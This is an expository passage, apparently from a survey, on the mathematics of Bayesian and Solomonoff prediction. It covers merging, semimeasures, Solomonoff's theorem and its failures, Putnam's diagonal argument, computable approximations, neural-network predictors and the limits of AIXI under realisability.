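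For total variation distance, a solution to any one of the three problems also solves the other two. The distance always tends to either 0 or 1, so a solution never has to match a predictor that only partly succeeds. And if ρ merges with μ, it also merges with every process that μ merges with.

For average Kullback–Leibler divergence, each problem is strictly harder than the one before. Finite-memory processes, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous ones, are an easy case. There are uncountably many of them, because their probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, but processes with rational probabilities approximate them closely on every sequence. A mixture over these countably many processes solves even the fully agnostic problem.

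The statistics of a stationary process do not change over time, although its memory may be unlimited. The same kind of mixture predicts all stationary processes, because finite-memory processes approximate them well enough as the memory grows longer. This solves the realisable problem for this class, but Ryabko shows that the fully agnostic problem has no solution, and the 2019 book shows that the non-realisable problem has none either.

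The proof in the book takes any fixed sequence x and builds a stationary process that predicts it. The process has a hidden counter that moves from j to j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to 1. When the counter is at j, the process outputs the j-th symbol of x. The chance that the counter starts at 1 and advances n times in a row is about 0.61/(n + 1)². The process therefore loses at most about 41 bits on the first million symbols of x, and its average loss goes to zero. Since such a process exists for every x, a solution to the non-realisable problem would have to predict every fixed sequence, which no predictor can do.

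In the fully agnostic problem, Bayesian mixtures can also fail when another predictor succeeds. Ryabko constructs a class with one member for each sequence that has a certain share of ones, say 11 per cent. Each member predicts like a coin of that bias as long as the data match its own sequence, and after any mismatch it always predicts the symbol 2. On its own sequence, a member loses about 0.5 bits per symbol. A coin of bias 0.11 achieves the same loss on all of these sequences. But a mixture over the members has to divide its weight among so many sequences that its loss doubles to about 1 bit per symbol.

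The fully agnostic problem can lack a solution only if the class is uncountable, because with a countable class the regret bound keeps the mixture's extra loss relative to each model below a constant. Ryabko advises choosing a class large enough to contain the true process, even if that makes a positive long-run error unavoidable.

### Priors that never find the truth

Smooth priors over uncountable classes carry another risk. A theorem of Doob's guarantees, under general conditions, that the posterior converges to the truth for every model outside a set with prior probability zero. In a countable class where every model has positive weight, that set is empty, so the guarantee covers every model. In an uncountable class, the set may contain a great many models. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) warns that for natural-looking priors in high dimensions, such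 sets are sometimes much larger than one would expect.

*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives fairly natural examples of this failure. In them, the location of a distribution, roughly its centre, is estimated without knowing the distribution's shape, and the Bayesian estimate does not converge to the true value. They found that this can happen even with the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over probability distributions.

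A simpler case from Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, shows how a Dirichlet process can go wrong. The prior has a best guess H for the unknown distribution and a number α, which is how many observations the guess is worth. After N observations the forecast is

α/(α + N) · H + N/(α + N) · (observed frequencies)

With a fixed α, the influence of H fades as N grows. This can change if the statistician is unsure how far to trust H and puts a prior on α as well. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process are discrete, so some values should repeat. If the real data come from a continuous distribution, no value repeats, which is likely under the model only if α is very large. With an exponential prior on α (of rate 1), the inferred α grows in proportion to N, and the forecast keeps about 32 per cent of its weight on H however large N becomes. With a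 half-Cauchy prior, which gives large values of α more probability, the forecast converges to H, and the data have no influence in the limit. With a half-normal prior, which gives large values less probability, the forecast converges to the true distribution.

All three priors can have full support, meaning that they give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, where distributions are close if they give similar probabilities to ranges of values. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that convergence follows if the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. The even prior over coins meets this stricter condition. Linero's priors do not, because a discrete distribution gives probability zero to the exact values that a continuous one produces, which makes the divergence infinite. Linero came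 across this mistake while reviewing other researchers' work. The example relies on real-valued data, so it does not carry over directly to an agent with finitely many possible observations, whose data must contain repeats.

### What countability costs

Restricting the prior to a countable list loses little predictive accuracy. If some predictor merges with every process in a class, some countable mixture does too, and the extra average log loss from using a countable mixture grows at most logarithmically with the amount of data. A bigger problem arises when the true process is missing from the particular list in use. The constant bound on the loss then no longer applies, and the quality of the forecasts depends on how closely the listed models approximate the true process, and sometimes on their weights.

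All of this concerns a predictor whose forecasts do not affect the data. For an agent, a small average error may not be enough. A predictor that is badly wrong only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 such errors in the first million steps, and its average error goes to zero. But if one of those steps is the choice between the two doors, a single error can trap the agent permanently. Ryabko left open in 2009 whether the main theorem has a counterpart for agents, which would say that if some agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment of a class, then so is some Bayesian agent with a countable prior.

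## Which worlds Solomonoff induction can learn

Restricting a predictor to a countable list of processes does little harm as long as the true process, or something close to it, is on the list. Solomonoff's list includes every process that a computer can simulate. The finished theory uses a slightly wider class, and the extra members explain some of the predictor's stranger failures.

### Machines that read random bits

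The theory uses monotone machines, a type of Turing machine. A monotone machine reads input bits one at a time and writes output bits one at a time, and it cannot erase what it has written. If the input bits come from a fair coin, the output is random too, and each machine has its own distribution over outputs. Three simple machines show the range:

- The copier writes down each bit it reads.
- The zero-writer ignores its input and writes zeros for ever.
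- The quitter copies its first bit. If that bit was 1, it goes on copying. If it was 0, it never writes anything again.

| Output begins with | Copier | Zero-writer | Quitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The quitter's probabilities for the four two-bit strings add up to only 1/2, because half the time there is no second bit. A probability assignment that can lose probability in this way is a semimeasure. It satisfies

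ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), for every string x

and if the two sides are always equal and the total is 1, it is an ordinary probability measure.

To find the probability that a machine's output begins with x, add 2^(−n) for every n-bit input that makes the machine write x. To avoid double counting, Solomonoff (2003) includes only inputs that would no longer produce x without their last bit (*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*). A program can compute this sum in stages by running the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−n) each time another input produces x. The running total never falls, and it approaches the probability. A function that can be approximated from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. We can't tell how far the total still is from the probability, because an input that hasn't produced x so far may do so later. As Sterkenburg explains,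 the distributions that monotone machines produce are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

A universal machine can imitate all the others. It reads a code word that names a machine, then treats the rest of its input as that machine's input. A toy version might use the code words 0 for the copier, 10 for the zero-writer and 11 for the quitter. There are two ways to work out the probability that its output begins with 00:

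- **Random programs:** the inputs 000 and 10 both produce 00, so the probability is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8.
- **Weighted mixture:** the code words have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/8.

The answers agree because the chance of reading a machine's code word acts as its prior weight. For a real universal machine, the mixture ξ contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, with a weight of roughly 2^(−K(ν)). Conversely, every mixture over this class with positive, computable weights is the output distribution of some universal machine.

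Sterkenburg points out that generating the input with a biased coin instead of a fair one leads to the same class of priors, although a program's probability then no longer depends only on its length. The proof of convergence uses dominance, however one describes the weights, so Sterkenburg doubts that the theory gives much support to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

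### Why the class includes machines that stop writing

Solomonoff induction admits all monotone machines, including those that stop writing, because a program can list them by going through every possible machine description in order. If it admitted only machines that go on writing for ever, the mixture would be over all computable measures. It would dominate each of them, and the convergence proof would still work. But no program can list exactly these measures, since it would have to work out which machines never stop writing, which is a form of the halting problem.

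With the wider class, a program can therefore approximate the mixture from below. The mixture is then a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it mixes over. The class of computable measures can't contain a mixture over all its members, by an argument of Hilary Putnam's that the next section explains.

The drawback is that the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. In the toy example, after a first 0, the mixture gives probability 0.6 to a second 0 and 0.2 to a 1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that no second bit ever comes. Solomonoff scales the two forecasts up until they add to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. This normalised predictor is a proper probability measure, but no program can approximate it from below.

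Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that the sequence could instead include the end of the world as an ordinary event, and regards semimeasures mainly as a technical necessity.

### Solomonoff's theorem

Suppose that the measure μ that generates the data is computable, meaning that a program can calculate μ(x) to any desired accuracy. Then μ is on the list, so the squared-error bound for countable classes applies. This gives Solomonoff's theorem, which states that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true ones with probability 1 under μ. For binary sequences, the total expected squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most about 0.35 · K(μ), plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. The mixture's forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, but the shortfall tends to zero because they converge to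 the true probabilities, which add up to 1.

The bound applies to the expected total error, but the actual total is unlikely to be much larger. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2006) measure the error at each step by the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. If the true model has weight 2^(−100), the expected total over all time is at most about 69, and the chance that the total exceeds 90 is less than one in 20,000.

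The theorem also covers worlds that involve chance, because it requires the probabilities to be computable, but not the sequence. For a fair coin, a very short program can calculate the probability of any string of n flips, which is 2^(−n). The flips almost certainly form an incomputable sequence, because there are only countably many computable sequences and the coin gives each one probability zero. The predictor's forecasts still converge to 1/2, and no forecaster who knows only the past flips can do better on average than forecasting 1/2.

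### Whether nature is computable

Cohen and Hutter call realisability innocuous for a class this large, and Schmidhuber's *The New AI* similarly describes the assumption that the true distribution is computable as "apparently harmless". Sterkenburg replies that it is still an inductive assumption, under which learning succeeds in some possible worlds and fails in others. Claiming that the class leaves nothing out means accepting a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that nature produces only what a computer could generate. Sterkenburg considers that claim hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to statisticians' computational limits.

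Scientists test a theory by calculating what it predicts, so every theory that has passed such a test makes computable predictions. This pattern may result from how scientists test theories, so the success of physics doesn't settle whether the world is computable.

No finite set of observations could show that the world is incomputable. Every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence, since a program can simply contain the string. But that program is about as long as the string, and the error bound grows with the length of the program. If the shortest description of the world takes a trillion bits, the world is computable and the theorem applies, but the bound allows a total squared error of about 350 billion. The squared error at a single step is at most 1, so the bound gives no information about the first 350 billion steps. The theorem guarantees good forecasts within a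 realistic time only if the world has a short description, which is a much stronger assumption than computability.

Solomonoff induction can also predict some incomputable worlds well. A coin whose bias is an incomputable number is not in the model class, but Laplace's rule is. If Laplace's rule has a prior weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's log loss over a million flips is at most 120 bits higher than the loss from predicting with the true bias.

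An incomputable sequence without any randomness can be learnable too. Let the n-th bit be 1 if the n-th computer program eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. No program can compute the whole sequence, but the first n bits can be computed from two numbers, n and the number of ones among those bits. If we run the first n programs in parallel until as many have halted as there are ones, the rest will never halt. A program that prints the first million bits therefore needs about 80 bits for the two numbers, plus a fixed amount for the instructions. The mixture's total loss on those million bits, and therefore its number of wrong guesses, can't be much larger than the length of that program.

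The predictor fails completely on other incomputable sequences, such as the one that always continues with the bit the predictor rates less likely. The regret bound still holds there, so someone who only wants to keep up with the best computable predictor doesn't need to know whether physics is computable. But *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) states that Solomonoff induction does not guarantee convergence to the true probabilities if μ is not computable.

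### Failure on some random sequences

Even when μ is computable, the forecasts may fail to converge on a set of sequences with total probability zero. One might hope that these are all freaks, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a sequence that is not a freak, which is that it passes every test of randomness that a program can carry out. Leonid Levin found an equivalent definition that uses the universal mixture. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if there is a constant c such that

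ξ(x) ≤ c · μ(x), for every initial part x of the sequence

so the mixture never out-predicts μ by more than a fixed factor. With probability 1, μ produces a sequence of this kind.

Hutter and Muchnik proved that convergence can fail even on a Martin-Löf random sequence. Earlier attempts to prove the opposite, including one in a standard textbook, contained errors. The n-th bit of their sequence is 0 if ξ assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n) to the previous bits followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. This rule keeps the probability ξ assigns to the first n bits at or below 2^(−n), the fair coin's probability, so the sequence is random for the fair coin.

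The rest of the proof is easier to follow in terms of gambling. Any semimeasure corresponds to a strategy for betting on the next bit at fair odds. The gambler's wealth after a string is the semimeasure's probability for that string divided by the fair coin's, and missing probability is money thrown away. If ξ's forecasts converge to 1/2 along the sequence, its gambler's wealth changes less and less from one bit to the next. Hutter and Muchnik construct another lower semicomputable semimeasure whose gambler's wealth repeatedly drops from 1 to 1/2 along the sequence and climbs back to 1. An equal mixture of this semimeasure and ξ is also universal. If ξ's forecasts converge, the wealth of the mixture's gambler keeps swinging, so the mixture's forecasts do not converge. At least one of the two universal predictors therefore fails to converge. A second proof explicitly constructs a universal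 predictor that fails.

This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because the sequences on which the forecasts fail to converge, including this one, together have probability zero under a fair coin. The result shows only that convergence with probability 1 does not guarantee convergence on every random sequence.

Later work extended the failure to other predictors and other measures. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, reports Lattimore and Hutter's result that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for the fair coin. Saarinen also extends the 2006 result to any computable measure, such as the 0.7 coin, that keeps the probability of each next bit more than some fixed ε away from 0 and 1. For each such measure, some universal predictor fails on a sequence that is random for that measure.

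The failure occurs because the class includes semimeasures. Hutter and Muchnik also prove that a mixture over only the computable measures converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. However, this mixture cannot be approximated from below, and the class was widened to include semimeasures to make that possible.

### A pattern in every second bit

In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11 …, each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. This pattern is easy to notice, and it lets you predict the even bits correctly without knowing the odd bits in advance. Lattimore and colleagues proved that on some sequences of this kind, the ordinary Solomonoff predictor does not fully learn the pattern, because the probability it gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

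*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the construction uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability at least a fixed amount below 1.

Solomonoff's theorem does not apply to this sequence, because the process that generates the odd bits is not computable. If the odd bits were fair coin flips, the whole process would be computable and the predictor would learn the pattern with probability 1. The theorem requires the whole process to be computable, including the parts that nobody is trying to predict. In many practical problems, only one part has a simple rule. For example, a program that recognises handwritten characters has to predict the right label for each image, but not which image comes next.

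The normalised predictor does learn every computable pattern of this kind. Normalising only redistributes the missing probability, so the ordinary predictor's shortfall must, in the limit, consist entirely of missing probability. The mistake is therefore less serious than it first appears, because the ordinary predictor assigns negligible probability to the wrong bit and a noticeable probability to there being no further bit.

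Normalising does not restore the error bound, however. For a computable sequence with a k-bit description, the errors sum to at most about 0.69k. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) show that for repeated bits the normalised predictor's errors shrink to zero, but their sum can be infinite. The sum of the squared errors, or of the errors raised to any other power greater than 1, is always finite, but the paper's bound on this sum is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern.

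We could prove a better bound if the class contained a second predictor that follows the pattern on the even bits and copies the first predictor's forecasts on the odd ones. The two would differ only on the even bits, so dominance over the second would limit the total loss there. But a machine that can only approximate ξ from below can't in general reproduce its forecasts, so the class may not contain this second predictor.

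Kusum makes the argument work for a different predictor. Its programs can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs that use the same device. The rival is then in the class, and the total log loss on the bits fixed by a pattern is at most the pattern's description length plus a constant. Kusum's predictor also learns patterns that fix only the probabilities of certain bits. Whether the ordinary normalised predictor can learn such patterns is an open question.

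### The choice of universal machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each gives a different prior. One universal machine can imitate another if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity of a model by at most the length of that program. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the bound on the total squared error can change by about 350. Solomonoff's theorem holds for every universal machine, but the constant in its bound depends on the machine. This constant is negligible over an infinite future, but it may strongly affect how well a real learner predicts from the limited data it sees.

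Suppose that on some machine the model "heads for ever" has weight 2^(−10). A new machine reads one extra bit at the start. If the bit is 0, it writes a million heads and then tails for ever; otherwise it behaves like the old machine. The model "a million heads, then tails for ever" now has weight 1/2, and "heads for ever" has 2^(−11). After a million heads, if we ignore all other models, the new predictor gives tails a probability of 0.999. If heads comes up again, the predictor loses about ten bits, the weight of the tails model drops to zero, and the forecasts recover. The total loss stays within the 11-bit bound.

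Solomonoff treats the choice of machine as a way for researchers to build in what they already know. Giving useful concepts short codes shortens the description of the true process and reduces the error. Solomonoff also uses description length to explain why a system that has learned to answer algebra questions will make new mistakes when asked about linguistics. A process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so the bound on errors is higher.

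Sterkenburg argues that this freedom undermines the idea of a single universal prior. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights of a mixture, so it is as subjective as any other choice of prior. For any finite sequence, one can choose two universal machines whose probabilities for it differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Even with two fixed machines, there are infinite sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. But if a computable μ generates the data, both machines' forecasts converge to μ's with probability 1, and so to each other.

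Averaging over all universal machines replaces the arbitrary choice of a machine with an arbitrary choice of hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over the machines. Young (2026) acknowledges this in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* and proves that the averaged priors form exactly the same class as the original Solomonoff priors. Each averaged prior is therefore the prior of some single universal machine.

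The average is more useful for learning from a collection of separate sequences, such as a set of documents. Each sequence shifts the hyperprior towards machines that predict it well. If all the sequences come from the same computable source, the total extra loss stays below a constant, so the average extra loss per sequence goes to zero. The constant is the logarithm of one over the source's weight in the hyperprior, so learning can still be slow if that weight is small.

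## What is lost when the universal predictor must be computable

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable world, but no program can compute it. Any predictor that runs on a real machine is computable, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails in some computable world. Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

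### Putnam's argument

Take any computable predictor p for sequences of zeros and ones. We can build a sequence against it, one bit at a time:

1. Run p on the bits so far to get its probability for each possible next bit.
2. Write down the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.
3. Repeat with the longer sequence.

The bit that appears never had a probability above 1/2, so p does no better than random guessing, however much data it receives. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program that contains a copy of p can carry out the three steps. Someone who knew that program would predict every bit correctly. (If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, it may not recognise an exact tie. It can then pick the bit that looks less likely, whose true probability is at most slightly above 1/2.)

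Laplace's rule, for example, starts with a tie, so the first bit is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. This produces another tie, and the sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. For a predictor that always forecasts 1/2, every step is a tie and the sequence is all zeros. In general, the program for the sequence is only slightly longer than the program for p, so if p is simple, the sequence it fails to predict is also simple.

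We could add the alternating sequence to the model class, but the enlarged mixture is a new computable predictor, and we can construct a new sequence against it in the same way. No computable mixture can include the sequence constructed against it. If the mixture gave that sequence a prior weight of 2^(−10), the regret bound would limit its total loss there to 10 bits, but it loses at least one bit per symbol, and so more than 10 bits after eleven symbols. For the same reason, the class of computable measures cannot contain a mixture over all its members. So for any agent that engineers can build, realisability can hold only for a smaller class than the one in the theory. The environments left out can take little more computing time per bit than the predictor needs for one forecast.

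Putnam believed that scientists avoid the problem by using the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far. This method settles on the true hypothesis if it is computable and somebody eventually proposes it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and no program can supply a hypothesis for every computable sequence. A Bayesian with the same outside supply would do just as well.

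### How the universal mixture escapes

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, turn Putnam's argument into a short proof that the universal mixture ξ is incomputable. If ξ were computable, the sequence z built against it would be computable too, and would have some prior weight w > 0. Then for every t,

2^(−t) ≥ ξ(z₁z₂…zₜ) ≥ w > 0

The first inequality holds because every bit had probability at most 1/2, and the second follows from dominance. But 2^(−t) tends to zero, so it eventually falls below w, a contradiction.

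A program can still approximate ξ(x) from below, but that isn't enough for Putnam's construction. The second step requires knowing that a probability is at most 1/2, and a lower bound that may still rise can't establish that.

The forecasts are harder to compute than the probabilities of whole strings. The forecast of a 1 after x is the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x). The approximations to both numbers rise as the computation continues, so the approximated ratio can move in either direction. It converges to the right value, which makes the forecast limit computable. But the latest approximation is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and nobody can tell how far off it is.

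Leike and Hutter proved that no other program can approximate the forecasts from below, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that adapts Putnam's. If such a program existed, we could build a sequence by writing zeros until the program's lower bound on the probability of another zero exceeds 1/2, then writing a 1, and repeating. The bound must eventually exceed 1/2 each time, because otherwise the zeros would continue forever, and ξ learns to predict such a sequence because it is computable. The resulting sequence is also computable, but it contains infinitely many ones that each had a forecast probability below 1/2, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

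Leike and Hutter also classify two variants of the prior:

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's mixture | can be approximated from below | limit computable |
| Normalised mixture | limit computable | limit computable |
| Mixture without the programs that stop writing | not limit computable | not limit computable |

The result in the last row is proved for particular universal machines. Excluding programs that stop producing output makes the prior easier to interpret, but then no algorithm can produce approximations that converge to it.

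Allowing limit-computable predictors does not provide one that is universal for its own class, because Hutter proved that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. Sterkenburg points out that the same obstacle returns at every higher level of computability. In practice, anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor must also stop calculating at some point and make a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

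### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff induction undermine each other. The argument has five steps:

1. The universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders reply that any two universal priors dominate each other, so their forecasts merge with probability 1.
2. No program can compute a universal prior. Defenders reply that programs can approximate one, for example by limiting how long each candidate program may run.
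3. An approximation that people or machines can use must be a computable probability measure.
4. By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
5. Two approximations may rule out different sequences. They are then not absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so nothing guarantees that they merge.

The reply about convergence therefore holds for priors that nobody can use, and may fail for their usable approximations. The disagreement can even approach its maximum. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, the first gives positive probability to the total variation distance between them tending to 1.

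For example, suppose Ann gives equal weight to a fair coin and to "zeros for ever", while Bob considers only the fair coin. After twenty zeros, Ann gives "zeros for ever" a probability above 0.999999 and Bob still gives it zero. At the start, Ann thought this disagreement had an even chance of arising. Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor is an approximation of Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine and finite limits, so even priors as crude as these count.

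Neth objects to accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, because such approximations would all rule out the same computable sequences. Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid that kind of assumption about the world.

Another reply is that an agent's real prior is the universal one, and the approximations are only tools for calculating with it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, since such an agent can apparently represent and act on only a computable one.

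A stronger reply is to give up the guarantee for all computable worlds. If the true process has positive weight in both approximations, both merge with it, and so with each other. An equal mixture of the two also never loses more than one bit relative to either. This is enough for many purposes, but it relies on realisability for a particular, limited list of models. The choice of list then matters, and the theory of universal priors provides no rule for choosing it.

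Neth accepts that none of this is a problem for subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as a statement of personal assumptions, but it is a problem for those who want an objective prior. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" that real systems could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable approximation loses universality, the property that made algorithmic probability a standard, and that the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

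### How wrong a close approximation can be

Putnam's argument shows that a computable predictor must fail somewhere. In October 2026, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much a good approximation can lose in a particular world. They measure the quality of a predictor ρ by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture ξ, in bits:

η = expected log loss of ρ − expected log loss of ξ, when ξ generates the data

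η is a natural measure of a trained system's error. If each training sequence comes from a model drawn at random according to the prior weights, ξ has the lowest possible expected loss, and η is the amount by which the system's expected loss over a whole sequence exceeds this minimum.

Li and Teng prove that in any world μ in the class,

total expected squared error of ρ ≤ 1.1 × ( log₂(1/w(μ)) + η/w(μ) )

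For a universal prior, w(μ) is roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so the bound for the approximate mixture is of order K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ). With η = 0.001 and K(μ) = 30, and ignoring constants, the first term is 30 and the second is about 1.07 million. The bound for the exact mixture has only the logarithmic term, so its total squared error would be at most about 30 ln 2, or 21.

The second term is not just a weakness of the proof. For every η > 0, there are infinitely many worlds in which some predictor within η of the mixture has a total error of this order. The construction works as follows:

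1. Choose a world that outputs a fixed sequence, beginning with a string y that has a very small probability q under ξ.
2. Let ρ copy ξ everywhere, except that for N steps after y, along the world's sequence, it forecasts 1/2.
3. Each changed forecast adds at most one bit to the expected loss in the cases where it is used. When ξ generates the data, those cases have probability at most q, so η is at most Nq.
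4. In the chosen world, y is certain to appear. Each of the N forecasts of 1/2 then adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of N/2.

If q is 2^(−30) and η is 0.001, N can be about 1.07 million. The predictor then guesses blindly for over a million steps, which adds a thousandth of a bit to the expected training loss. Li and Teng make q about as small as the world's own weight by using worlds that output a string with no short description, followed by zeros forever.

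The bad predictor is different for each world, and no single predictor can be this bad in many worlds of similar weight. The prior-weighted average of the extra squared error is at most 0.693η, or about 0.0007 in the example. The one bad world contributes 0.0005 to this average. A system can therefore have a low average error and still fail badly in a rare world.

The error guarantee is better for groups of worlds than for single ones. If a family of tasks makes up 1 per cent of the prior and η is 0.001, the predictor's average error within that family exceeds that of a mixture over the family alone by at most about 5.8. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add more training data for important but rare tasks. They also show that changing the universal machine matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one. If the translation program is c bits long, the bound on the average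 error has a term proportional to 4^c · η as well as one proportional to c, and 4^c is about a million when c is 10.

The work is theoretical, with no experiments. Combined with Putnam's argument, it implies that no computable predictor stays within a finite η of the universal mixture over an infinite future. If one did, its total error would be finite in every computable world, but on Putnam's sequence it makes a squared error of at least 1/2 at every step. For real predictors, the bounds apply to sequences of a fixed length, and η must grow without limit as that length increases. This growth may be extremely slow, because Putnam's sequence can have a tiny prior weight.

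### Whether neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks on the output of random programs for a universal machine. To make this feasible, they limited the programs' length, number of steps and output length. The resulting prior approaches Solomonoff's as these limits rise. A network's forecasts would match those of the limited prior if it had unlimited data, could represent that prior, and was trained by a method that found the right settings. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic.

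In their experiments, larger networks predicted better. The largest transformers (the networks behind language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older kind of network) matched the optimal Bayesian predictor on sequences where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. This shows that a network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture over a fairly narrow model class. Nobody can run the same check against Solomonoff's predictor, because its forecasts are incomputable.

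Only the limit of this process is universal. Each trained network is computable, so Putnam's construction yields a sequence that the network never learns. The obvious program for that sequence contains all the network's weights, so with a billion 16-bit weights it could be 16 billion bits long. The network is therefore unlikely to encounter the sequence by chance, although anyone who can query the network's forecasts can generate it. Li and Teng's result is a more practical concern, since a low average training loss is compatible with large errors in much simpler worlds.

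Other researchers make the stronger claim that ordinary language-model training already approximates Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, attribute this view to Wan and Mei and reject it. Log loss rewards a network for matching the distribution of its training data, whatever that distribution is. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated data from random programs, but human text has a different distribution, and the training objective does not convert it into Solomonoff's prior. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei explicitly assume in a later version of their argument that the prior they construct is already close to Solomonoff's.

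Any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's for some universal machine, so the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction is testable only if it is made more specific. Zenil and colleagues tested a consequence of the regret bound. If a mixture gives weight 0.10 to a simple code that predicts from symbol frequencies, much like Laplace's rule, the mixture can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind that code. They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits from a fixed class of programs. After 24 symbols, every model had exceeded this limit, with the best 4.5 bits behind the simple code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

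The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the chosen weight of 0.10, and a mixture could give the code a much smaller weight. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the code, which would fit weights between about 1/128 and 1/8,000. Other models kept falling further behind. This is evidence that they are not mixtures with any substantial weight on the code, though no finite test can exclude a very small weight. Zenil and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to the newest frontier systems, such as Fable and Astra. They say that these systems also construct explicit models, such as programs, and are better but still limited candidates for this kind of induction.

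## What realisability does and does not guarantee for AIXI

A weather forecaster's predictions don't affect the weather, and the forecaster sees an outcome after every one. But an agent sees only what follows the actions it takes, as the two-door example showed, so the prediction theorems cover only its forecasts along the history that its own policy produces.

### Correct forecasts of the agent's own future

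Suppose an agent follows a policy π in the true environment μ. Together, π and μ assign a probability to every history, and so do π and the mixture ξ. If μ is in the class, the distribution from ξ dominates the one from μ, so the two merge. The value of a policy is an average of a quantity between 0 and 1. If two distributions differ by at most D on every event, the values they give therefore differ by at most D as well. Leike concludes that, with probability 1,

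V(π, ξ; h) − V(π, μ; h) → 0

as the history h grows. This holds for every policy, including AIXI's own, so AIXI comes to know how much reward its behaviour will bring. (The result needs μ to be in the class, which excludes any world that contains AIXI itself, because AIXI considers only computable environments and, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, is not computable.)

AIXI chooses the policy with the highest value in ξ. To be sure that this policy is nearly optimal in μ, we would also need to know that AIXI does not underrate the alternatives. If it overrates an alternative, it will switch to it, collect less reward than expected and revise its estimate. But it has no reason to try an alternative it underrates, so that mistake can last forever.

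### An agent that never leaves

Suppose an agent is in a room where it receives a reward of 0.1 per step. It can leave at any time but can't come back. It gives a prior weight of 0.95 to a model in which every step after leaving has reward 0, and 0.05 to one in which every step after leaving has reward 1. The second model is true.

Leaving has a value of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 in the mixture, and staying for ever has a value of 0.1. Waiting n steps and then leaving has a value of 0.1(1 − γⁿ) + 0.05γⁿ, which is below 0.1 for every n and every discount factor γ. So the agent stays. Both models predict a reward of 0.1 for staying, so the true model's weight remains at 0.05. The agent predicts every reward correctly but collects only a tenth of the reward it could have had.

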